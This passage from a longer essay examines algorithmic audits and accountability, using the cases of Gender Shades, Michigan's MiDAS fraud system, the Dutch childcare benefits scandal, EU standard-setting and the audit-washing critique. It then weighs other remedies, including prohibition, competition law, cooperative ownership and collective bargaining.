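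| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The improvement is too large to be chance. Microsoft's product went from misclassifying about 56 of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in the photographs to misclassifying about four. It is harder to show that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose their three companies at random, and those companies might have updated their products anyway.

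Still, the named companies improved within months, and most for the group that *Gender Shades* had identified. Microsoft and IBM also responded publicly to the study. I would be surprised if the study had no effect. A researcher could find out how much such publicity matters by testing ten companies, publishing the results for five chosen at random, and later retesting all ten.

The companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect in the retest, which weakens its results, so a product could do much better on portraits of politicians than on other faces. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women in its own test, which used different photographs and settings, while the retest found 17 per cent.

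The audit seems to have worked because the companies feared damage to their reputations and the loss of customers. The people the products had misclassified got no compensation and no say in whether anyone scanned their faces. A more accurate product is also more useful for surveillance, so a company that corrects these errors can end up with more power over the people it used to misclassify.

### Michigan's false findings of fraud

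Customers of a face-analysis company can switch to a competitor, but people claiming unemployment benefit in Michigan had only one agency to deal with. In October 2013, that agency introduced software called MiDAS to detect fraud.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' filings and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. If claimants didn't reply within ten days, or picked the wrong answer, the system automatically found them guilty of fraud. The agency could then charge penalties of up to four times the benefits and take the money from wages and tax refunds without a prior hearing. Carmelita Colvin, a student living near Detroit, got a letter in 2014 saying she owed over $13,000, and she couldn't work out why (Undark, *Government’s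 Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*).

Claimants had a right of appeal, which was supposed to catch mistakes, but few used it. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period up to August 2015, or about 7 per cent. In another 62,784 cases, people received a penalty and did not appeal.

Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined 22,427 fraud cases with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Cen and colleagues credit the review to Michigan's Auditor General, but reports from the time say the agency conducted it. When the findings became public, the congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every case, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

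The agency finished that larger review in August 2017. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Across both groups, the agency reversed about 70 per cent of its findings. The well-known 93 per cent figure applies only to the first group. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, claimants had received too much but had not intended to defraud anyone, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. These claimants might still have to repay the benefit, but they would not owe a penalty of four times its value.

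Investigators' findings were wrong less often than the computer's, though the agency may have referred stronger cases to investigators. Their findings were still wrong often enough that adding a human reviewer would not have solved the problem.

The agency found its own errors through an internal audit and began refunding $20.8 million, but it did so under outside pressure. In one federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed during settlement negotiations to suspend automatic fraud findings and review past cases individually. The claimants could leave the audit to the agency, but they needed some way to force the agency to do it.

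The findings then helped other claimants in court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeals court used the 93 per cent figure to assess the risk that the state would wrongly take people's money. No claimant could have calculated that figure from her own file. The individual officials used the responsibility gap as a legal defence, arguing that MiDAS, not any person, was responsible. The court rejected this argument because the officials had implemented and overseen the system.

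Even with that figure, the claimants struggled to get evidence. MiDAS's contractors said its decision rules were trade secrets. The agency proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning it. It also disclosed that several contractors' mailboxes were gone, and that some had been deleted after it was told to preserve evidence. The judge ordered the agency to hand over much of the material, but excluded the claimants' expert on algorithms because their lawyers had not followed the rules for disclosing his testimony.

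*Cahoo* settled in 2023 for $180,000, which four people shared. A class action against the agency settled in 2024 for $20 million, to be shared by about 3,000 claimants. That averages less than $7,000 each before any legal fees, roughly a decade after the false accusations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American welfare systems and treats MiDAS as the only one where the full cost of reversing such a policy is visible.

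Later audits have had trouble getting the facts. Escher, Banovic and Green (2026) describe how missing data hampered them. In its reply to a state audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed its difficulty in making changes on an ageing system and dependence on its vendor. The agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) presents easier access to its own data as a benefit of a $78 million replacement. An auditor can't get much information from an agency that has trouble retrieving its own records. Meanwhile, Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state has begun using Google's AI to review applications for food aid.

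### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had good evidence of wrongdoing years before most parents got any help. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check by hand. The model counted foreign and dual nationality as signs of risk, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026). But most of the financial damage came from the next step, when officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small unpaid contribution or a missing document. Verma and colleagues put the number of families falsely accused of fraud at over 20,000.

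In March 2017 one of the tax authority's lawyers advised that it had wronged a group of parents and owed them compensation, but her superiors did not follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, published a report reaching a similar conclusion, but he could only recommend compensation. The Data Protection Authority could impose fines, but it did not publish its finding that the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully until July 2020.

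Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that the law required parents to repay in full even after a minor mistake. A parent could therefore prove in court what had happened and still lose. An audit of the risk model would not have changed that, because the repayment rule was not part of the model.

Parliament had passed the strict law, but it could also make ministers explain themselves. Two of its members, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions while journalists published parents' stories. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath, and in December 2020 it concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised the government, the courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised each wronged family at least €30,000, though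 many waited a long time for full compensation.

A Dutch court's 2020 judgment on SyRI, which people sometimes confuse with this scandal, concerned a different system for detecting welfare fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, explain that the court struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to privacy. Campaign groups were among those who brought the case, so it didn't depend on a family first losing its benefits and finding a lawyer. But the judgment's immediate effects were limited because the court ruled only on the circumstances of that system.

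### What larger collections of cases show

The Michigan and Dutch cases are famous because the harm was enormous and somebody eventually exposed it. Three studies from 2026 cover more cases, but they too can only include ones that somebody noticed.

Pi and colleagues started with 87 candidate cases from news reports, earlier research and a public database of AI incidents, and kept 43 in which affected people or their allies made specific demands. They found six common responses from institutions: denying responsibility, denying harm, restricting who could complain, defending the algorithm, keeping it secret, and making small or slow concessions. Air Canada, for example, denied responsibility by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes.

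The quickest successes came where the harm was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. Britain dropped its A-level grading algorithm within the year because it could use teachers' assessments instead. In Idaho, disabled people sued in 2012 over software that had cut their care budgets. They won in court and reached a settlement by 2017, but the state had still not fully carried out the settlement in 2026. People who win such cases may have to keep monitoring the institution for years.

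Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 and asked whether the people bringing them had obtained evidence about the system. Among the 120 cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence (93 per cent) and in one of the 11 where they had none (9 per cent). Among those with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether they succeeded.

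Those percentages are less informative than they look. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and that strong cases are more likely to get evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case. Forty-eight cases were unfinished. If every unfinished case with access failed and every one without it succeeded, the success rates would be 72 and 64 per cent. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on 11 cases. One researcher did all the coding, and some totals differ slightly between tables.

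Six of the eight cases that failed despite access were against online platforms. US law shielded the platforms from liability for what users had posted, so the plaintiffs lost even after detailed scrutiny of the algorithms. Good evidence is of little use when the law favors the other party, as the Dutch repayment rule did.

Cen and colleagues examined 13 cases or groups of cases in depth. They describe a circular problem in which a court won't order a company to disclose evidence until the plaintiff shows why she needs it, and she can't show that without seeing the evidence. They chose the cases by hand, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. Their survey of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials, is more systematic. They found 24 proceedings in which defendants had contested access to its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

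These studies share several of their best-known cases, including those from Idaho and Houston, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. They also can't count people like our loan applicant, who may never suspect that anything went wrong. They are good evidence of the obstacles people face when they challenge a system, but not of how many people could win if they tried.

### What a refused applicant would need

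Suppose an auditor finds that our bank's system wrongly refuses self-employed people. To use that finding, the applicant needs to know that the system assessed her and how the fault affected her score. She also needs a way to force a review of her case, permission to use the audit report as evidence, and a court or official who can give her a remedy. These needs add detail to the earlier conditions that findings should reach affected people and lead to consequences those people can trigger. Existing law meets some of these needs better than others.

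| What she needs | US loan applicant | New York City job applicant | EU loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Of the refusal, but not generally of the software | Yes, if the employer accepts that the hiring law applies | Yes for fully automated decisions, and more widely from December 2027 |
| Explanation | The main reasons | None under the hiring law | The logic of a fully automated decision, and the system's role in other decisions from December 2027 |
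| Power to start an examination | She can complain, but can't demand an audit | She can complain, but can't demand an audit | She can complain to the data protection authority, and go to court if it ignores her |
| Audit report as evidence | If the bank publishes it or a court orders disclosure | The published summary, in a claim under another law | If one exists and national rules give her access |
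| Remedy | Damages if the bank broke credit law | None under the hiring law | Human review of a fully automated decision, and compensation for breaches of data protection law |

The EU seems to offer affected people the most recourse, mainly because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it added that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This comes close to an individual audit, but it covers only how the system used one applicant's data, not whether the system fails self-employed people in general.

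A case from the Houston school district shows why an explanation may not be enough. The district used a private company's software to score teachers by their students' test results, and relied partly on the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Even the teachers' expert, who saw some of the code under a court order, couldn't reproduce the scores, because each score depended on every other teacher's results. The judge held that if secret scores prevent a fair process, the remedy is to stop using them for such decisions. He did not order the company to reveal its secrets. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

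Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how the result changed. In his invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. She wouldn't need a lawsuit or access to the model's internals. However, the company might make its test version behave better than the real one.

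This would help our applicant in a way an aggregate audit cannot, because a finding about self-employed people in general doesn't prove that her own refusal was wrong. But few people have time to design 50 tests. Stewart suggests standard sets of changes and publicly funded testing services, which would in effect let affected people order small audits.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that explaining individual decisions makes people less dependent. She criticises official explanations that tell people what to change to get a different result. If the bank told the applicant that it would lend to her after two more years in her job, she would have a clearer route to a loan and another reason to stay in a job she wanted to leave. She still couldn't question why the bank gave those two years so much weight. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system publicly, by standards that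 people set through politics. Stewart's proposal avoids part of this criticism because the applicant chooses what to test, but it still lets the bank decide what counts as a good borrower.

### When a passed audit protects the company

A company can also use an audit as evidence against the person complaining. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant challenged his sentencing court's use of COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica had investigated. The state's supreme court let courts keep using COMPAS without disclosure of how it weighed his answers. The court relied partly on validation studies from elsewhere, including one from New York, although nobody had completed such a study for Wisconsin. It did require a written warning about these limits with future scores, but the warning doesn't help a defendant find out whether his own score is wrong.

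Courts have cited TrueAllele's validation studies both for and against disclosing its code. A California court refused a defendant access partly because published studies supported the program. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, partly because the developer or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. The court was also influenced by an audit of a rival program's code, which had uncovered a flaw that earlier validation had missed. Without that audit, the defendant would have found it much harder to show why he needed to see the code.

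Legislators have reasons to give audited companies some legal protection. Fear of lawsuits may have discouraged New York employers from publishing their audits, and it could also lead companies to avoid asking auditors difficult questions. Connecticut offers companies an evidentiary benefit if they pass outside verification. That could persuade more companies to take part, but a weak audit could then defeat a good claim by someone the company harmed.

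The weight a pass deserves depends on what the auditor tested. Suppose 10 of every 100 lending systems have a certain fault, and an audit catches half of the faulty ones and wrongly fails none. Five of the 95 systems that pass are still faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of the fault from 10 per cent to about 5. If the audit never tested for that fault, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A judge who doesn't know what the auditor tested can't tell which figure applies.

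Courts could admit an audit as evidence only if the company gives the plaintiff the full report, and without presuming the company innocent because of it. Companies don't always want to share their audits. Workday has withheld its internal audits in a lawsuit over its software for screening job applicants, claiming that they are confidential legal work. Some confidentiality may encourage honest internal reviews, but a company shouldn't be able to withhold an audit that it wants a court to trust.

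### Giving affected people a part in the design

All these remedies come after someone has built the system. Maas's second proposal is to involve affected people earlier, through participatory design and value-sensitive design. In participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian workplace projects in the 1970s, the people who will live with a technology help create it. In value-sensitive design, developers identify everyone a system could affect, find out what matters to them, and turn those values into technical requirements.

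These methods can give affected people a say in decisions that most auditors take as given. If our bank consulted self-employed borrowers before choosing its training data, they could point out that their incomes vary from month to month. They could also argue about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Participation fits Pettit's democratic view of freedom better than many audits do, because affected people would help decide the rules as well as check that the bank follows them.

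The usual objection is that developers choose whom to invite. They can pick people who are likely to agree, ask them only about minor features, and ignore their answers. The bank could then advertise its consultation as it might advertise a friendly audit. Applicants who depend on an invitation for their safety are still under the bank's power. Even a sincere developer will have trouble finding the right people, since nobody knows who will apply for a loan in three years.

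German works councils show that participation can give affected people power over a decision. Employees elect the council, so the employer can't choose friendlier representatives, and it needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Rejected loan applicants would find it harder to elect such a council because, unlike employees, they don't share a workplace. They don't know one another and may have little in common beyond the refusal.

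A borrowers' association or consumer group could represent borrowers affected by a bank's AI system if the law gave it a seat in decisions about the system, access to audit findings and the right to demand a new examination. The group would have to answer to borrowers, and it would need money that didn't come from the bank. It would also still need an auditor, because taking part in decisions would not show whether the finished system worked as promised. But it could tell the auditor which questions to ask, and take the audit report to a regulator or court if the bank ignored it.

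## Whether auditing leaves developers' power in place

Even if a borrowers' association could send an independent auditor into our bank every year, the bank would still decide that software should judge applicants, who counts as a good risk and how many wrongful refusals to accept. Some critics conclude that audits, even good ones, regulate this power without reducing it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

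1. Auditors take a system's purpose as given.
2. They test what they can measure.
3. Developers help to write the standards that auditors apply.
4. A company that passes an audit gains legitimacy.
5. Developers therefore keep their power, and other people find it harder to challenge.

The worry is older than modern AI. *The Audit Society* (1999), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, traces the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability. It argues that audits cannot deliver everything people expect of them, and that they impose their own values on the organisations audited. Auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls rather than its work. The organisation may then keep tidy records for the auditor and otherwise carry on as before, or reshape its work to suit the records. If an auditor checks that a loan officer signed off every refusal, a bank can collect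 the signatures without any officer reading an application.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses weaknesses that critics found in the book. The book drew mostly on Britain, tended to pick cases where the effects it described had already appeared, and didn't explain what causes or sustains those effects. It is therefore good evidence that auditing can become a ritual, but not of how often this happens. Each step of the argument about AI needs its own evidence.

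### Purposes that auditors don't question

In 2023 the AI Now Institute argued against relying on audits, citing Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald's complaint that the focus on fairness and accountability keeps people from asking whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu similarly warn in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that audits of hiring tools can seem to validate the pseudo-science behind some of them. For example, if software that supposedly reads honesty from applicants' faces scored every group above the median equally often, a New York City audit would report perfect impact ratios even though nobody had asked whether faces reveal honesty.

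Facebook's civil rights audit was much more serious but had the same limit. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and the auditors' 89-page final report was harshly critical. But the journalist Casey Newton observed that even if Facebook adopted every recommendation, one person, who oversaw the communications of 1.73 billion people a day, would still decide nearly every hard case. The auditors examined how well Facebook used its power but did not address whether anyone should have that much.

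Auditors can ask about purpose if their criteria cover it. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government agencies were using. Besides checking calculations, it asked how the government had decided to use the algorithms, what officials did with the results and how citizens were affected. Six of the nine failed, but the court had selected algorithms for their large impact or high risk of misuse, so the failure rate is weak evidence about Dutch government software in general.

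Still, there is good reason not to let auditors decide whether a system should exist. The decision is political, and an unelected expert who made it would herself have a great deal of unaccountable power. Auditors should therefore probably respect the limit that the first premise describes, provided that a legislature has considered the system's purpose before the audit.

### Measurable tests

Auditors' preference for what they can measure has produced some strange results. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that violated people's privacy to get an outside assessment of their privacy programmes. Goodman and Tréhu cite Chris Hoofnagle's finding that one such assessment, which compared Google's conduct with Google's own goals, suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, the company lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken wiretapping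 law.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines outside standards for auditing the software that interprets DNA evidence in criminal cases. It finds that an audit can arguably comply with a standard without achieving what the standard's creators wanted, and that the standard still lends such an audit credibility.

But a narrow test can be strong if it matches a clear legal duty. The AI Now Institute itself contrasts broad audits with inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the hotel comparison site Trivago. Trivago had advertised that it would help people find the cheapest room. Its algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid, and in about two thirds of listings the most prominent offer was not the cheapest. The regulator only had to show that the listings contradicted the advertising, and a court later fined the company A$44.7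 million.

### Who writes the standards

The evidence for the third premise is strongest in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and use suitable data, but leaves much of the detail to "harmonised standards". Once the European Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, any developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. This method began with product safety, where engineers can test whether a toy burns too easily, which is a different kind of question from how much bias is acceptable in a lending system.

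A joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI standards. The bodies don't publish a list of participants, so for its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Only 13, or 9 per cent, came from civil society. The consultancies included Ernst & Young, which also audits several of the largest online platforms.

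The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its method misses anyone who doesn't disclose taking part, so the percentages are rough. But the Commission accepts that industry has the majority. The percentages also understate a large company's advantage, because it can join the national delegation of every country where it has a branch. One participant described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

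The European Commission argues that technical standards need technical experts, and that civil society has more experts here than in other areas of product safety. In its reply to a later complaint from the same group, it adds that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers and that it can refuse a finished standard. However, it may not interfere in the technical content, and it says it holds no documents showing whom the experts work for. The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to her case record (2026). Two days later, she said in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she wanted the process to be more open.

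Legislators could choose another method. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports Yeung and Shaw's proposal that the Commission take charge of the most contested standards itself, as "common specifications". The third premise is therefore a strong criticism of how the EU is writing these standards, but it doesn't apply to every audit, because some rules aren't written by the companies they bind, as with Trivago and the law against misleading consumers.

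### Whether passing an audit protects developers

Audit-washing is the clearest support for the fourth premise. Goodman and Tréhu add that when regulators rely on audits, companies may do only what the audited standard requires, because they have little reason to do more.

The AI Now Institute claims more broadly that audits displace laws with clear prohibitions. It points to the industry's enthusiasm for voluntary frameworks. In 2022, for example, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that prescriptive regulation was premature. But companies that like voluntary frameworks may still oppose compulsory audits. Industry lobbied to narrow New York's audit law, employers paid for audits and then hid the results, and Google argued against giving auditors its source code. Companies would have little reason to do any of this if audits only strengthened them. Audits also didn't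 displace all other regulation in the EU, which adopted the Digital Services Act and a new competition law for large platforms in the same year.

Auditors can also reply that their findings supply the evidence for bans and lawsuits. The AI Now Institute agrees that independent audits such as *Gender Shades* were pivotal in rousing campaigners, some of whom helped persuade San Francisco in 2019 to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. But if the case for a ban rests on error rates, a developer can answer it by reducing the errors, as Microsoft largely did. People who object to face recognition because it helps the police track them therefore need an argument that would hold even if an audit found no errors.

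Facebook's case is a problem for both sides. The audit produced such damning headlines that the company hardly gained legitimacy from it, so the fourth premise fails there. Yet Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said that Facebook would not make every change the auditors called for. Nobody could compel it to, which shows that a company can keep its power even after failing an audit.

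### A model of compliance without improvement

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use game theory to explain how a company can satisfy every visible requirement and still do too little about harm. They call this "proxy compliance". Applied to our bank and its vendor, the model has three steps:

1. The vendor chooses how open its system will be to inspection, and how much to spend on preventing harm.
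2. The bank adopts the system if it meets a minimum standard of openness, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
3. The system may cause harm. If evidence of the harm comes to light, the vendor faces a penalty.

The bank monitors less if it is locked in, because evidence of a fault is of little use to a customer who can't credibly threaten to leave. In the model, its leverage over the vendor is proportional to 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the cost of switching, so the bank keeps half its leverage when *s* is 1 and a tenth when *s* is 9. The vendor expects less monitoring and meets only the minimum standard of openness, since more openness would cost money and expose it to penalties. It also spends less on preventing harm, because nobody is likely to find the evidence.

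Burnat and Davidson work through an example in which the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. They calculate the first three rows of this table, and the last row follows from their equations.

| Situation | Switching cost | Strength of independent audit | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 27% |
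| Easier to switch, with an independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Locked in, with an independent audit | 9 | 1 | 0% |

Easier switching reduces the harm by about 27 per cent. The audit removes all of it, even when the bank is locked in, and in this example a strength of 0.42 would be enough. Critics therefore have little reason, based on this model, to prefer competition to auditing.

The numbers are invented for illustration, however, and the audit is effective by definition, because its "strength" is the extra exposure to penalties that it creates for the vendor and that the vendor can't suppress. Burnat and Davidson warn that a real third-party audit can become proxy compliance, and that a captured or ceremonial one adds little strength. Their warning fits the evidence from New York, where employers controlled much of the process, and from Gujarat, where the factories' auditors began to tell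 the truth once the factories no longer chose or paid them.

The model also measures harm rather than power, and our applicant makes no choices in it. Even if the vendor prevented every harm, she would still have no say in what the bank counts as a good borrower. In Lovett's terms, an audit with real consequences makes the bank's power less arbitrary, but does little about her dependence on the bank or how much of her life it has power over. The critics are therefore right that much of the power stays in place, but an independent audit can make it easier to challenge.

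### When auditors and the state dominate

Republican theory raises a different objection, which is that whoever gives auditors their powers may also dominate people. Pettit distinguishes private domination (*dominium*) from public domination (*imperium*). A bank that can treat applicants as it likes dominates them privately. A state can protect them by regulating the bank, but a state strong enough to do that may dominate everyone, including the applicants.

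A government could misuse audits by repeatedly ordering them for a developer that had criticised it, while overlooking the faults of a developer that supported it. Auditors may also need applicants' financial records, which other officials would like to see. The AI Now Institute notes a concern that rules giving researchers access to platforms' data could encourage the police to demand more of it too.

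Pettit doesn't conclude that the state should leave private power alone. Under his tough-luck test, public power doesn't dominate people who share equally in controlling it. This suggests that legislation should set out in advance whom the state may audit and against what criteria, that a court should hear appeals, and that auditors should not impose penalties themselves. Affected people also need a right to object, because a company won't complain that an auditor was too lenient.

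Goodman and Tréhu describe two further protections. The first is legal liability, which investors and regulators can impose on financial auditors who miss a misstatement or knowingly help a fraud. But if the standards for AI audits are vague, auditors who fear a lawsuit may be too cautious to conclude anything useful. The second is a proposal by Ben Wagner and colleagues for "auditing intermediaries", independent of both government and companies, which would examine platforms and safeguard the personal data involved. Like all auditors, these intermediaries would need to be inspected themselves.

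A recent European case shows one of these checks at work. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its platform creates, and X published its report with parts blacked out. The European Commission, which supervises platforms, refused to disclose the full report. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, the Ombudsman decided in May 2026 that the Commission had been wrong to rely on a general presumption of secrecy instead of examining the report itself. The Commission did have to answer to another institution for its refusal, but the inquiry had taken about 20 months, and the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to publish anything.

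This objection is a good reason to limit auditors' powers carefully but a weak reason not to have auditors. A large developer facing a hostile regulator can hire lawyers, appeal and lobby, while our applicant can do none of that when the bank refuses her. An overbearing audit system would be most dangerous for small lenders who can't afford lawyers and for members of the public whose records the auditors handle.

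### Remedies that change who holds power

If audits mainly make developers' power less arbitrary, other remedies have to reduce people's dependence on developers, limit the scope of that power or transfer it to others. Four such remedies have been tried, and external auditors still have work to do under each of them.

**Prohibition** limits what power can be used for. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned "social scoring", which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated contexts or out of proportion to that behaviour. It also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An auditor can tell an employer that its emotion detector is inaccurate, but a ban also protects workers from an accurate one. Legislators have to decide in advance what to ban, and may forbid something useful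 or miss something harmful. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal, so the ban doesn't help our applicant. Someone also has to inspect a product sold as fraud detection to find out whether it is really social scoring, though establishing what a system does is usually easier than judging whether it does it fairly.

**Competition law** reduces dependence. The AI Now Institute cites the European Commission's case against Amazon, which runs a marketplace and competes with the independent sellers who use it. In 2022 Amazon made a binding commitment not to use those sellers' private data to compete against them. An auditor could have reported that Amazon was using the data, but could not have forbidden it. An independent trustee, a role close to an auditor's, monitors whether Amazon keeps the commitment. The investigation took more than three years, and the sellers still depend on Amazon's marketplace.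 The EU's newer Digital Markets Act also combines competition law with auditing, requiring the largest platforms to submit an independently audited description of how they profile consumers.

**Public or cooperative ownership** changes who is in charge. A credit union is a lender owned by its members, who each have one vote for its board. Our applicant could in principle help elect the people who set the cut-off, which no auditor can offer her. But one vote counts for little at Navy Federal, the biggest credit union in the United States, with about 13 million members. In 2023 CNN analysed public mortgage data and reported that Navy Federal had approved more than 75 per cent of white applicants for one common type of home loan and less than 50 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio below 0.67. The gap was the widest among the 50 largest mortgage lenders. Navy Federal replied that the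 data left out credit scores and other information it uses. Audits are meant to resolve disputes like this one, which outsiders couldn't settle without access to Navy Federal's records.

AI developers can also be publicly owned. In 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose code, training data and parameters are open to anyone. A bank could run it and an auditor could inspect it without permission from a vendor or the developer. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, and catching up would take far more public money. Public ownership doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since the agency that falsely accused Michigan's claimants of fraud belonged to the state.

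**Collective bargaining** gives affected people some control over how an AI system is used without changing who owns it. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated. An audit of the studios' software would not have given writers the right to refuse to use it. But the writers went without pay during the strike, and the contract protects only the people it covers. Others affected by AI, such as loan applicants, can't strike for similar protections. The disclosure rule also depends on the studios' honesty, because a writer may not be able to tell whether a draft is AI-generated.

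German law deals with that problem by combining bargaining with outside expertise. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary when a works council has to assess an employer's use of AI, and the employer pays for the expert. Where the employer needs the council's agreement, the expert's findings go to people who can refuse to give it.
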